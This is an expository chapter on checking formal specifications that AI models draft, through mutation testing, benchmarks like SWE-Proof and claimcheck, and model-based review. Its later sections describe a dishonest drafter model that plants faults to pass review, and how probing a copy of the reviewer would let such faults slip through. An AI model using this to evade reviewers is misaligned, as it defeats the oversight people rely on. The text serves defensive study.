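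In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow presented the possible back door at a leading cryptography conference. NIST declined to withdraw the generator because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers. But under the requirement, a generator is unsuitable if someone with the right number could predict its output, whether or not anyone has kept that number, as Bernstein and colleagues also argue.

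NIST could have replaced $Q$ with a point that anyone could check. Instead, it added an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products had to use the original points to be certified.

Many cryptographers thought the generator had been abandoned by the end of 2007, but dozens of commercial libraries offered it. It was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. To see whether the attack worked in practice, Bernstein and others put points whose $d$ they knew into four TLS libraries. They first had to repair the generator in one library, where it didn't work. On a cluster of 16 processors, breaking a connection took less than three seconds for one version of BSAFE and about an hour for the other.

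NIST began withdrawing the generator only after September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It immediately advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it announced the generator's removal from the draft of a revised standard (NIST, 2014). The final revision, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015), came out in June 2015. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write that NIST handled the problem quickly. That is fair counting from September 2013, but formal withdrawal came almost eight years after the conference talk and more than ten after Kelsey's question.

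Kostyuk and Landau see strong reason to believe that the NSA knew the relation between $P$ and $Q$. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose one so slow. Nobody has publicly produced $d$. NIST withdrew the generator without settling the NSA's intent, and it could have done the same in 2007.

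In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) admits that NIST had many reasons to reject or change the Dual EC DRBG generator. NIST staff relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that they lacked, and they ignored or played down outside criticism. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey adds that the early drafts weren't public, which made it hard to get comments from academics. In one of those drafts, he had marked a passage on the generator's security as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". A reviewer who asks a model to explain the definitions in its own draft depends on the drafter in the same way.

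## Testing a drafted specification by machine

A reviewer can run some tests on a draft by machine, and the results don't depend on who wrote the draft or how anyone explains it. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability and vacuity | The draft alone | A case it permits and a case it forbids, or a proof that there is none | Drafts that are consistent but wrong |
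| Examples | The draft, with right and wrong results | The examples it misjudges | Cases nobody wrote down |
| Known faulty version | The draft and a program with a known fault | Whether the program fails to verify | Every other fault |
| Mutation testing | The draft and a correct program | The share of altered programs it rejects, and a list of the rest | Faults that no alteration on the list produces |
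| Single behaviour | The draft and a program | A proof that the draft permits only what the program does, or a counterexample | An error that the draft and the program share |

### Testing the draft alone

A reviewer can check for contradictory assumptions by having the verifier try to prove "false" from the precondition. If the proof succeeds, as it does immediately for `|a| < 0`, the specification is vacuous. If it fails, there may still be a contradiction that the verifier can't find, so it is better to search for a concrete case that the draft permits.

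A check for contradictions in a specification should search for a permitted case that people care about. If the specification assumes that each dose from a pump is at most 10 mg and at least 500 mg, no dose can meet both assumptions. But a pump that never delivers anything meets them, because it has no dose that could violate them. A search for any permitted case would find this idle pump and report no contradiction. To expose the problem, the search has to require at least one dose.

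A specification can also hold trivially because of a feature of the language. Some verifiers prove any postcondition for a function that never returns, unless the specification also requires the function to return. The pipeline that built the specifications in *SWE-Proof* scans each file for such loopholes, including unfinished proofs, without running the verifier.

The clock-hour draft for the drug pump passes all these tests. At 13:00 it permits 10 mg and forbids 11 mg, so it is satisfiable and not vacuous.

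### Running the draft on examples

An *executable specification* can run as a program that takes an input and a result and returns "true" if the specification permits that result. Lahiri's Python postcondition for removing duplicates is executable. The pump's specification isn't, because `forall t` covers infinitely many minutes. A tester can restrict `t` to the 1,440 minutes of one day, or have a verifier decide each example by proof.

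*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses proof to check examples against the specifications of 110 Dafny programs, which average about 23 lines. A test in Dafny can call a function and assert what it returns. Dafny checks the assertion using only the function's contract, not its code, so the assertion verifies only if the contract forces that result. A test that verifies shows that the contract rules out every wrong result for that input, whereas running an executable specification on a wrong result shows only whether the specification rules out that one.

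One of the programs searches a list for a value and returns a position where the value occurs, or −1 if there is none. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that put no constraint on results below −1. The program verified, but every test failed. In another attempt, the model wrote a postcondition that required the *first* position, although the requirement allows any. Ordinary tests can't reveal this extra restriction. For the value 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], the test asserts that the result is 0 or 3, so a postcondition that forces the result to be 0 passes.

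A *negative test* asserts something that the contract should not guarantee, here that the result is 0, so the tester expects verification to fail. When the postcondition was too strong, the assertion verified, which exposed the fault.

The models received each program with a plain-language description and the tests, and had to add the specification and whatever else Dafny needed for a proof. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together succeeded on 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. Faria and colleagues then compared the specifications for all 110 with ones written by experts and found 106 equivalent. The other four were too strong. One demanded too much of the result, and three covered inputs that the description excludes, such as an empty list. With negative tests, Opus repaired all four.

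Faria and colleagues conclude that the tests exposed every defect in the specifications. That seems too strong, because the original tests missed these four, and the paper reports using negative tests only on those programs, after the comparison by hand had found the faults. But none of the final specifications was too weak, which is the more dangerous fault in a safety specification, and this is partly because of the tests. In 7 of 165 failed attempts by Opus, the program verified and only the tests showed that a postcondition was weak or missing.

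A failed test is more useful if it points to the part of the requirement that the draft gets wrong. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, built a system called VeriSpecGen for this purpose:

1. A model splits the description into single requirements. "Find the most frequent element" becomes three: the list isn't empty, no element occurs more often than the result, and a stated rule settles ties.
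2. For each requirement, the system produces inputs that the precondition should reject, correct results that the postcondition should accept, and wrong results that it should reject. It records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the draft handles each test correctly. If it can do neither, a model judges that test.
4. When a test fails, the model revises the part of the draft that belongs to the same requirement. For the list [1, 2], the rule for ties selects 1, but the first draft also accepted 2, so the model had to repair the condition on ties.
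5. When every test passes, a model tries to write new ones that break the draft.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on the specification task of VERINA, a Lean benchmark. Across several models, it improved on simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points, and splitting the description contributed most to the improvement. The record of which test belongs to which requirement should also help human reviewers see if a requirement has no test with a wrong result. But if the model leaves a requirement out of its list, that requirement gets no tests, and the record doesn't reveal the omission.

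To expose the fault in the clock-hour draft, a tester needs tests with more than one dose, because no number of single-dose tests will reveal it. Suppose each test has two 10 mg doses, the first at a random minute and the second 1 to 59 minutes later, with every gap equally likely. Doses *g* minutes apart fall in different clock hours with probability *g*/60, and the average gap is 30 minutes, so half of these tests expose the fault.

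### Faulty programs and mutants

A reviewer can test a specification against many inputs at once by trying to verify a program with a known fault. Verification should fail, but a failed proof isn't enough, as with the faulty C programs that Wang and colleagues studied. The reviewer should also look for an input on which the program actually breaks the specification.

Mutation testing can be used when software is new and has no earlier versions with known faults. It makes small changes to a correct program, usually to one operator or constant at a time. The *kill rate* is the fraction of these altered programs, or *mutants*, that fail to verify.

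Suppose the pump gives at most one dose per minute, and this line decides whether it may give `d` milligrams in minute `t`:

```
if delivered(t - 59, t) + d <= 10 { give(d); }
```

The line adds the new dose to everything the pump delivered in the preceding 59 minutes. This program satisfies both the faithful specification and the clock-hour draft. Here is what happens to seven mutants:

| Change to the program | Faithful specification | Clock-hour draft |
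|---|---|---|
| `10` becomes `11` | rejects | rejects |
| `59` becomes `58` | rejects | rejects |
| `+` becomes `-` | rejects | rejects |
| `10` becomes `9` | accepts | accepts |
| `59` becomes `60` | accepts | accepts |
| `<=` becomes `<` | accepts | accepts |
| `59` becomes `t % 60` | rejects | accepts |

The mutant with `t % 60` counts only what the pump has delivered since the last full hour, and the clock-hour draft accepts it. This exposes the fault in the draft, but only if someone includes the mutant. Changing one operator or constant at a time produces only the first six mutants, on which both specifications have a kill rate of 50%. Someone who thinks of a count that resets on the hour has probably already seen the fault.

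The kill rate alone doesn't show whether a specification is good. The other three surviving mutants are only more cautious than necessary, so a safety limit should permit them. In contrast, a faithful specification for sorting numbers would reject any mutant that ever returns a different list from the original program.

Ji's method, FAST ("Fuzzing-Assisted Specification Testing"), uses a project's ordinary tests to sort the mutants that verify. In one of Ji's examples, a function adds one to every number in a list. The specification checks the numbers in the result but not the length of the list, so a mutant that also drops the last number verifies, but it fails a test that expects [1, 2, 3] for [0, 1, 2]. FAST classifies the gap in the specification as a mistake because the tests require something that the specification doesn't. If a mutant verifies and also passes the tests, either the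 specification allows its behavior intentionally or the tests have the same gap, and a person may have to decide which.

For the pump, FAST would report the mutant with `t % 60` as a mistake if the tests include two doses on either side of the hour. It might also raise a false alarm. If an ordinary test expects the pump to deliver 10 mg on request, the mutant with `<` in place of `<=` would not deliver it, and FAST would report a gap in the specification, although nobody meant the safety limit to guarantee delivery.

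For the Diem payment system, FAST tried simple changes one after another. Larger projects have too many possible mutants to try them all, especially if changes can be combined, and verification is slow. Amazon's TLS code, for example, takes seconds to test but tens of minutes to verify. For such projects, FAST borrows a method from security testing. It keeps the mutants that come closest to verifying, measured by the number of errors the verifier reports, and changes them further.

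FAST can miss gaps inside loops. A mutant may fail to verify only because the loop invariants still describe the original program, even though the specification allows what the mutant does. The kill rate then overstates the specification's strength.

### Proving that only one behaviour remains

A verifier can sometimes prove that a specification permits only what a given program does, which avoids trying mutants one by one. *VeriEquivBench* describes how to do this in Dafny. Ordinary verification shows that the program's result satisfies the postcondition. For the converse, a short script has the verifier try to prove that any value satisfying the postcondition equals the program's result.

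Suppose a program returns the larger of `a` and `b`, and the postcondition requires only that the result be at least `a`. A verifier can prove that the program satisfies the postcondition, but the reverse proof, that any result satisfying the postcondition is the one the program returns, fails because for `a = 1` and `b = 2` the postcondition also permits 1.

*VeriEquivBench* uses these two proofs to score specifications without comparing them to an expert's reference answer. This is useful because experts' answers aren't very reliable. In one existing benchmark, an earlier analysis found 10% of the expert specifications wrong, and the paper's review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. But the two proofs are hard to get. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, passed on 76% of the problems in an older, easier benchmark and on none of the new ones, even with four attempts at each.

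The proofs compare the specification with the program, not with the requirement, so a specification copied from faulty code would pass. *VeriEquivBench* therefore adds a step in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to check.

Specifications that deliberately allow more than one behavior can't pass this test. Even the faithful pump specification permits many patterns of doses, including none, so the reverse proof fails for it as it does for the clock-hour draft. Most safety specifications state limits, so this method is more useful for functions with one right answer.

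### SWE-Proof's pipeline

The correct specifications that *SWE-Proof* gave Claude Opus 4.8 came from a pipeline that combines most of these methods. The agent that drafts each specification also rewrites the official fix in a form the verifier can handle.

In one of the issues, histograms in the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of the figure. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the figure and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the requirement about the sides, any larger box around the figure would also satisfy the specification.

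The draft then has to pass a series of mechanical gates:

- The fixed code must verify.
- The faulty code must fail to verify against the same specification. If the fix repairs several behaviours, there is a separate faulty version for each. The 500 issues have 1,709 faulty versions across the three verification languages, and all of them fail.
- Each specification must kill at least 80% of the mutants of the fixed code.
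- The specification and proof must contain none of the forbidden constructs, such as `sorry`.
- The official fix must pass the project's own tests.

Over these 500 issues and a second set of larger ones, the verifiers rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants, a kill rate of 98.8%. Another 211 mutants verified, and the verifiers reached no verdict on the remaining 83. *SWE-Proof* gives the rate as 99.17%, apparently leaving out those 83. The required rate is below 100% because a mutant may change only what the specification deliberately leaves open. The specification may use axioms to describe existing functions that the program calls and the fix doesn't change, and the pipeline tests these axioms by running the real functions.

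Next, model auditors that haven't been shown the official fix look for flaws in the specification. To show that it is too weak, they try to write a wrong program that still verifies. To show that it is too strong, they look for correct behaviour that it rejects, such as an input on which it disagrees with the repaired project. They also write correct programs that work differently from the official one, all of which should verify.

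An auditor who claims that a specification is weak must produce a program or an input that demonstrates the weakness, and the pipeline runs it. If the attack succeeds, the specification goes back to the drafting stage, and the program that broke it becomes a permanent test. Drafters may not simply narrow the precondition until the attack stops working, because the specification would then no longer cover the case that exposed the weakness.

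The two sets now come with about 7,850 correct programs that must verify and 15,630 wrong ones that must not. Many of the wrong ones are attacks that once succeeded. Running all these programs through the verifiers took 87 hours, while verifying the finished specifications took 8.4. *SWE-Proof* describes these targeted attacks as a stricter test than mutation, and the pump example supports this. An auditor who reads `t % 60 == 0` in the clock-hour draft could quickly write a program that exploits it, but standard mutations would never produce one.

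In the final audit, auditors found incorrect programs that passed verification for only 2 of 3,002 specifications, counting versions in structured prose. This low number is expected, because the pipeline had already sent back the specifications that earlier attacks broke. In the same kind of audit, auditors rejected many specifications that models wrote without the pipeline, so the auditors can evidently find faults.

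The pipeline couldn't handle 22 of the 266 larger issues in any of the three verification languages. Most of these 22 only involve renaming or moving code. The old and new versions therefore compute the same values, so a specification about values can't accept one and reject the other.

Different specifications of the same fix can pass every gate. One fix to the web framework Django clears an object's identifier in memory after the program deletes the object from the database. The pipeline accepted four specifications of this fix, three formal and one in prose. One formal version also specifies what must happen if the database rejects the deletion. Another requires only that the identifier be cleared and the number of deleted rows be reported correctly. Only the prose version requires that clearing the identifier not cause another database query. All four rule out the original fault, but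 a program can satisfy one and violate another.

*SWE-Proof* accepts that no formal guarantee can show that a specification matches an intent stated in ordinary language. Its pipeline represents the intent by the text of the issue, the human-written tests and the official fix, which can conflict. For example, one issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposes capping a threshold at 1, but the official fix sets it to infinity, and the hidden test requires this. The pipeline's specification must therefore also require infinity, contrary to the issue's proposal.

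Some auditors had to look for disagreements between specification and issue. They reported none in the 3,002 specifications, so they apparently didn't count this one. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to predict whether a fix passes the project's tests. But reviewers of a draft for a new system have no official fix, and often no tests, so they can judge the draft only by the requirement.

### Who supplies the examples

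Except for the tests that use only the draft, every method here also needs examples, a faulty program or a correct program. If the drafter supplies these too, the same misunderstanding can affect both them and the draft. For example, a model that applies the pump's limit to each clock hour would write a test that labels 10 mg at 12:59 and another 10 mg at 13:00 as permitted. Its draft would pass this test even though a faithful specification would fail it.

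VeriSpecGen is vulnerable to this problem. Models split the requirement, choose the inputs and alter correct results to make wrong ones. The correct results come from running a reference program, which either is supplied with the task or was written by a model. Ye and colleagues use only the program's results and never derive the specification from its code, so the specification cannot copy the code directly. But if the program reflects a misreading of the requirement, the tests will still push the draft towards the same mistake.

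FAST depends on independent sources. Ji argues that a project's specification, code and tests are unlikely to contain the same mistake because, ideally, different teams write them. In both projects Ji studied, a team of specialists who hadn't written the code wrote the specification. If one model writes all three, this argument no longer holds. Separate copies of the same model are probably a poor substitute for separate teams, since they will tend to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

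Because a dishonest drafter learns from every test it sees, reviewers should keep some examples and mutants hidden and replace any they reveal when explaining a rejection.

The same model can still be useful as an attacker that looks for wrong programs that verify against the draft. Reviewers can run any program it finds and see what it does without trusting the model, but if it reports finding none, they have to trust that it tried.

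People can supply the most important examples without training in formal methods. A pharmacist, for instance, could list dose patterns and mark each as safe or unsafe. If the pharmacist marks 10 mg at 12:59 followed by 10 mg at 13:00 as unsafe, a machine can immediately reject the clock-hour draft.

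## Review by other models

A language model can compare a formal draft with the original requirement, even when the domain expert can't read the draft. A pharmacist, for example, can judge a pattern of doses but may not be able to read `t % 60 == 0`. The model needs no examples, tests or working program. But its verdict can be wrong, so anyone relying on it needs to know how often it misses a fault and how often it flags a sound draft.

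### Four ways to set up the review

The drug pump's clock-hour draft can illustrate all four. It limits the dose only in periods that start on the hour, rather than in any 60-minute period.

In the simplest setup, a single model receives the requirement and the draft together and judges whether they mean the same thing. But a model that has just read "any 60 minutes" in the requirement is primed to find that condition in the draft, and may miss that it isn't there.

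*Back-translation* separates reading the draft from judging it:

1. A translator model receives the draft and its definitions, but not the requirement. It writes in plain language what the draft guarantees, such as "In every hour that starts on the hour, the pump delivers at most 10 mg."
2. A judge model compares this sentence with the requirement. It should notice that hours starting on the hour are only some of the 60-minute periods.

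If the translator loosely writes "at most 10 mg in any hour", the judge can't detect the difference from the translation. The drafter therefore shouldn't translate its own draft, since a dishonest drafter could choose that same wording to hide the difference.

Reviewers can also replace the overall question with a list of narrow ones:

1. A person or a model breaks the review into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the limit apply to the hour from 12:30 to 13:30?" and "Does it cover both drug lines?"
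2. A model answers each question separately.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers, for instance by rejecting the draft if any answer is "no".

A model that would approve the whole clock-hour draft might still answer the question about 12:30 correctly, but someone has to think to ask it.

The last setup needs a program as well as a specification:

1. A model reads the program and writes questions about its behaviour, each with the answer. For example, if the pump delivered 10 mg at 12:59, how much may it deliver at 13:00? A correct pump program gives the answer "nothing".
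2. A model that sees only the specification answers the same question. From the clock-hour draft, it should answer "up to 10 mg".
3. A separate model call compares the two answers. If they conflict, the program or the specification is wrong, and if the specification gives no answer, it may have a gap.

Because the questions come from outside the draft, they can expose a missing condition that nobody would notice by reading the draft. However, a faulty program whose counter resets on the hour would also give "up to 10 mg", so the answers would agree.

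### Claimcheck

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, October 2026) compared back-translation with a single judge on 3,234 cases, each pairing a requirement with a formal text. Of the formal texts, 362 are Dafny contracts from textbook programs. The rest are theorem statements from mathematics competitions, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and 656 in Rocq.

The two sides disagree in 1,380 cases. Amster and colleagues created the faults in the theorems by applying rules, such as negating the statement, changing a constant or turning "for all" into "there exists". The 182 faulty Dafny cases come from an existing benchmark that introduces an error into either the contract or the requirement, and all of them still verify.

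In tests of this kind, every sound case is usually an untouched original and every faulty case contains an edit, so a judge can do well by noticing edits without understanding what the text means. Amster and colleagues therefore made almost a third of all cases (1,029) by rewriting a formal text without changing its meaning. A contract for swapping two numbers shows the difference between such a rewrite and an edit that changes the meaning. `X` and `Y` are the inputs, and `x` and `y` are the results.

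| Version | Requirement | Contract | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | `ensures x == Y`<br>`ensures y == X` | Sound |
| Harmless rewrite | Swap two integers | `ensures (x == Y) && (y == X)` | Sound |
| Damaged contract | Swap two integers | `ensures x == X`<br>`ensures y == Y` | Faulty |
| Damaged requirement | Assign the second integer to the first | Same as the original | Faulty |

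In Dafny and Lean, a machine proved every rewrite equivalent to its original. The rewrites in Isabelle and Rocq follow rules that are valid for any statement, such as adding a double negation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 translated and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged. Sonnet also served as the single judge, in two versions. The plain judge got only the requirement and the formal text, while the informed judge also got the list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch that claimcheck gives its own judge. The score is the average of the percentage of faulty cases flagged and the percentage of sound cases accepted, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50.

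| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain judge and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the informed judge. On Dafny, it flagged 94.5% of the faulty cases and accepted 91.7% of the sound ones, while the informed judge flagged 92.3% and accepted 85.6%.

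On Lean, however, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Back-translation raised the share of sound statements accepted from about 70% to 87%, but it lowered the share of faulty statements flagged from 95.9% to 88.4%. It therefore missed nearly three times as many faults as the informed judge. Weighting both kinds of error equally is reasonable for a general-purpose tool, but in a safety review a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the informed single judge may be the better choice for Lean.

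The same caution applies to the version whose judge also sees the formal text. Amster and colleagues call it the weaker of the two, and it scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower, but it lost those points by rejecting more sound cases. The published figures imply that it caught slightly more faults in the three theorem languages.

Amster and colleagues also changed parts of the method to find out where the gain comes from:

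- Without the back-translation, but with the rest of the judge's instructions unchanged, the score fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points and ended below that of the informed single judge.
- When the translator could see the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of faults flagged fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of sound cases accepted held steady or rose.
- When the lists left out some of the harmless rewrites used in the test, the score changed by at most 0.8 points, so the lists weren't acting as an answer key.

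Detection drops when the translator sees the requirement, which is good evidence for withholding it. The translator apparently tends to restate the requirement instead of what the draft says.

Claimcheck's translator isn't completely blind, because it sees the method's name in each contract. In one case, the contract for a method called `remove_front` specified removing the last element of a list. The translator reported this correctly despite the name, and the judge flagged the contract. But a dishonest drafter could choose names and write comments that mislead the translator. To guard against this, reviewers could delete the comments and replace the names with neutral ones before the translator reads the draft.

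The test has other limits, most of which Amster and colleagues point out. Every case is a single contract or theorem, short enough to take in at once. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements simply negate the correct one, as do 83% in Rocq, and negations are the easiest faults to catch. The Lean and Dafny results are therefore better evidence of how well the method finds faults.

### Faults that models made themselves

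An earlier study, *Mathesis* (2025), made a similar comparison using Lean statements that models had written and people had graded. The study used the model DeepSeek-V3 in every role. Back-translation did worse than a single judge, with an F1 score of 0.65 compared with 0.85 (a perfect score is 1).

LeanScorer, which uses narrow questions, was the best method in that study, scoring 0.92. One model splits the problem into premises and conclusions. Another rates the formal version of each as a match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. A single major inconsistency is enough to reject the whole statement.

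The two studies may disagree because *Mathesis* used an older model, or because claimcheck's models have instructions on which differences to ignore. Back-translation may also work better on faults generated by rules than on the mistakes models make. This last explanation would matter most for reviewing real drafts, and neither study rules it out.

Other results for LeanScorer are mixed. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compared it with a single judge, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, LeanScorer's agreement with human experts was 0.766 and the single judge's was 0.603. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026), LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 94.9% of the wrong statements, but also 18.6% of the statements whose consensus label was "equivalent".

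*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used two models as judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each graded a Lean statement from 0 to 10, and the statement passed if it compiled and both grades were at least 9. On 59 outputs from the formal reasoning system Aristotle, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times. LeanScorer, running on an older model, matched it 45 times.

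People confirmed 44 of the 46 statements that passed, but that high share may simply mean that most of the drafts were sound to begin with. Of the 53 statements that compiled, the human majority rejected only six. The judges caught four of these, and the human reviewers were themselves divided over one of the two misses. Six faults are too few to estimate a detection rate. In a larger test by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty Verus drafts.

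### Fidelity Probes

In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) developed the method of answering questions separately from the code and from the specification. Their specifications are in ordinary language and describe old business software that a company wants to replace, so the old program is the standard that the specification has to match.

The main test used 15 programs from a sample credit-card application. At first, answers based on the specifications matched the code on 59% of 911 questions and contradicted it on 120. For the other 256, the specifications provided no adequate answer. Erata and colleagues had a model revise the specifications seven times, guided by failures on other questions. Agreement on the original 911 rose to 89%, with 46 contradictions and 59 gaps. When a model revised the specifications by reading the code, without such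 questions, agreement reached only 82%.

An expert checked samples against the code and found that 119 of 120 reference answers were right. The verdicts were less reliable, with 93 of 120 right for the first version of the specifications and 109 of 120 for the last. Five of the 30 edits the expert examined had introduced false claims.

The comparison would have to be stricter for a safety specification. Erata and colleagues treat an exact threshold as matching a general statement that the program checks a limit. This is sensible for a business summary, but in a safety specification the same rule would match "the pump checks the hourly dose" with "at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes".

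### How often a flag is right

About half the Dafny cases in the claimcheck test were faulty, so most flags were right. In practice the share of faulty clauses may be much lower. Suppose that reviewers run claimcheck on 10,000 clauses, each about as long as one of those contracts, and that 1 in 100 is faulty. Claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the faulty contracts and 8.3% of the sound ones. At these rates it flags

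- 94.5 of the 100 faulty clauses, on average;
- about 822 of the 9,900 sound ones, since $0.083 \times 9{,}900 \approx 822$.

The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\frac{94.5}{94.5 + 822} \approx 0.10,$$

or about one in ten. In general, if a share $b$ of the clauses is faulty, and the reviewer has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of right flags is $bd / (bd + (1-b)f)$. With one faulty clause in three, 85% of the same reviewer's flags would be right. Flags thus become less trustworthy as drafts improve, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

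The figure of one in ten is rough because the test had only 180 sound Dafny contracts. The true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 13%, which would put the share of flags that are correct between about one in six and one in fifteen.

Such flags are still useful. A person who checks only the flagged clauses reads about 920 instead of 10,000 and still comes across 94 or 95 of the 100 faults. But they have to check the nine-hundredth flag as carefully as the first, after finding that most of the others were wrong. The work is easier if the reviewing model has to support each flag with a program that exploits the fault, as the auditors in *SWE-Proof* did.

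Rejecting every flagged specification isn't practical, because a sound specification with 50 such clauses gets about four false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance that it gets none is $0.917^{50}$, or 1.3%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they had GPT-5.2 grade Lean translations that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had each made of 227 mathematical statements. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a later review classified only four of these (7%) as translation errors.

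Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did this later review, so it partly judged its own work. But on 69 earlier rejections, the review had agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. In nine pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations differently, but Lean proved them equivalent, so GPT-5.2 must have been wrong about at least one in each pair.

### Weaker reviewers of stronger drafters

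A weaker model reviewing a stronger one's drafts can raise false alarms, as GPT-5.2 did. The later review covered only the translations GPT-5.2 had rejected, so it couldn't measure how many faults GPT-5.2 missed in the newer models' work.

Claimcheck provides some evidence on how much a better method can help a weak reviewer. Amster and colleagues repeated their test with three other judges, keeping Haiku 4.5 as the translator and letting the judge also see the formal text. The table gives the range of scores across the four languages.

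| Judge | Plain single judge | Informed single judge | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |

DeepSeek did little better than chance as a plain single judge on Lean, and back-translation raised its score there by more than 27 points. Gemini, the strongest judge, gained at most 3.9 points from back-translation over the plain judge. Compared with the informed judge, the difference was less than a point in either direction. Presumably Gemini already reads formal text well enough that a translation adds little.

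A better procedure can therefore make up for much of what a weaker reviewer lacks, but not all of it. Even with back-translation, Luna and DeepSeek scored lower in every language than Gemini did as a plain single judge. Some of their gain may also have come from Haiku, if Haiku reads formal text better than they do. In that case, anyone using a weak judge still needs a capable translator they can trust.

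The test also gives little evidence about how the drafter's strength affects the results. Amster and colleagues changed the judge but used the same faults throughout, and no strong model had designed those faults to be hard to see. If the advantage of back-translation disappears as judges improve, it might return when drafts become harder to read, but their data don't show whether it would.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, did vary both sides, though they judged the actions of AI agents rather than specifications. Their system turns a user's instruction into narrow factual questions, has a model answer them from the agent's record, and leaves the logic to Dafny and an automatic solver. In one example, the user wants a trip that costs at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival if there is a flight. The model extracts a total cost of $750, an arrival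 on 16 March and a check-in on 15 March. The solver accepts the cost but rejects the dates because the check-in is a day before the arrival.

Zhou and colleagues ran a test of deception in which four versions of the model Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges. Ordinary model judges were 78–85% accurate with the smallest agent and 62–71% accurate with the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed above 90%, even with the smallest judge and the largest agent.

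This is encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over to specifications. When an agent claims to have downloaded a file, a small model can check the claim against a record of what the agent did, but there is no comparable record of what a specification was supposed to mean. FormalJudge also relies on a model to turn the instruction into formal constraints, which is the step that needs review here. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to this step and to the extraction of facts.

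### Drafters that try to pass the review

*SpecGuard* (Zeeshan, 2026) describes an adversary who writes a specification that the verifier accepts and that reads like the requirement, but doesn't guarantee what the requirement demands. TrojanSpec-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that assumes a hostile drafter, contains 1,024 planted faults of this kind.

SpecGuard, the accompanying detector, asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 four yes-or-no questions about a draft's completeness, independence, logical fidelity and internal consistency. It flags the draft if at least two answers are unfavourable. According to Zeeshan, it caught all 1,024 faults with a false-alarm rate of 6.8%, and 93.6% of its flags were correct. The project's baseline is a coarser set of questions based on FormalJudge and on *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), which combines the verdicts of several model judges into one score. SpecGuard's false-alarm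 rate was less than a quarter of the baseline's.

These figures need independent confirmation. TrojanSpec-Bench is one author's unreviewed project. Its demonstration page cites a code repository and a dataset but no paper, and doesn't explain how the faults were made. The page also calls the detector "Phase 10i", which suggests there were earlier versions. If Zeeshan chose this version because it did best on the same 1,024 faults, its results on new faults would probably be worse.

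The share of SpecGuard's flags that are correct also depends on how many of the drafts are faulty. The published figures imply that about half the specifications in the test were faulty. If only one in 100 were, about 13% of SpecGuard's flags would be correct, even if it still caught every fault.

A more basic limit of most tests of model reviewers is that no capable model looked for faults that the particular reviewer would miss. The faults in claimcheck came from rules and from an existing benchmark, and those in *Mathesis* and *Beyond Compilation* were honest mistakes. TrojanSpec-Bench assumes a hostile drafter, but its published description doesn't say that the faults were chosen to get past SpecGuard.

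Such a search needn't be difficult. Suppose a drafter can run a copy of the reviewer, and the reviewer misses 5.5% of faults, as claimcheck did on Dafny. If each new fault has this chance of being missed, independently of the others, the chance that the reviewer misses at least one of $n$ faults is $1 - 0.945^n$. This exceeds one half at 13 faults and reaches 94% at 50. Amster and colleagues ran their models with randomness set to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce but also means that a draft that passes the drafter's copy will very probably pass the real review.

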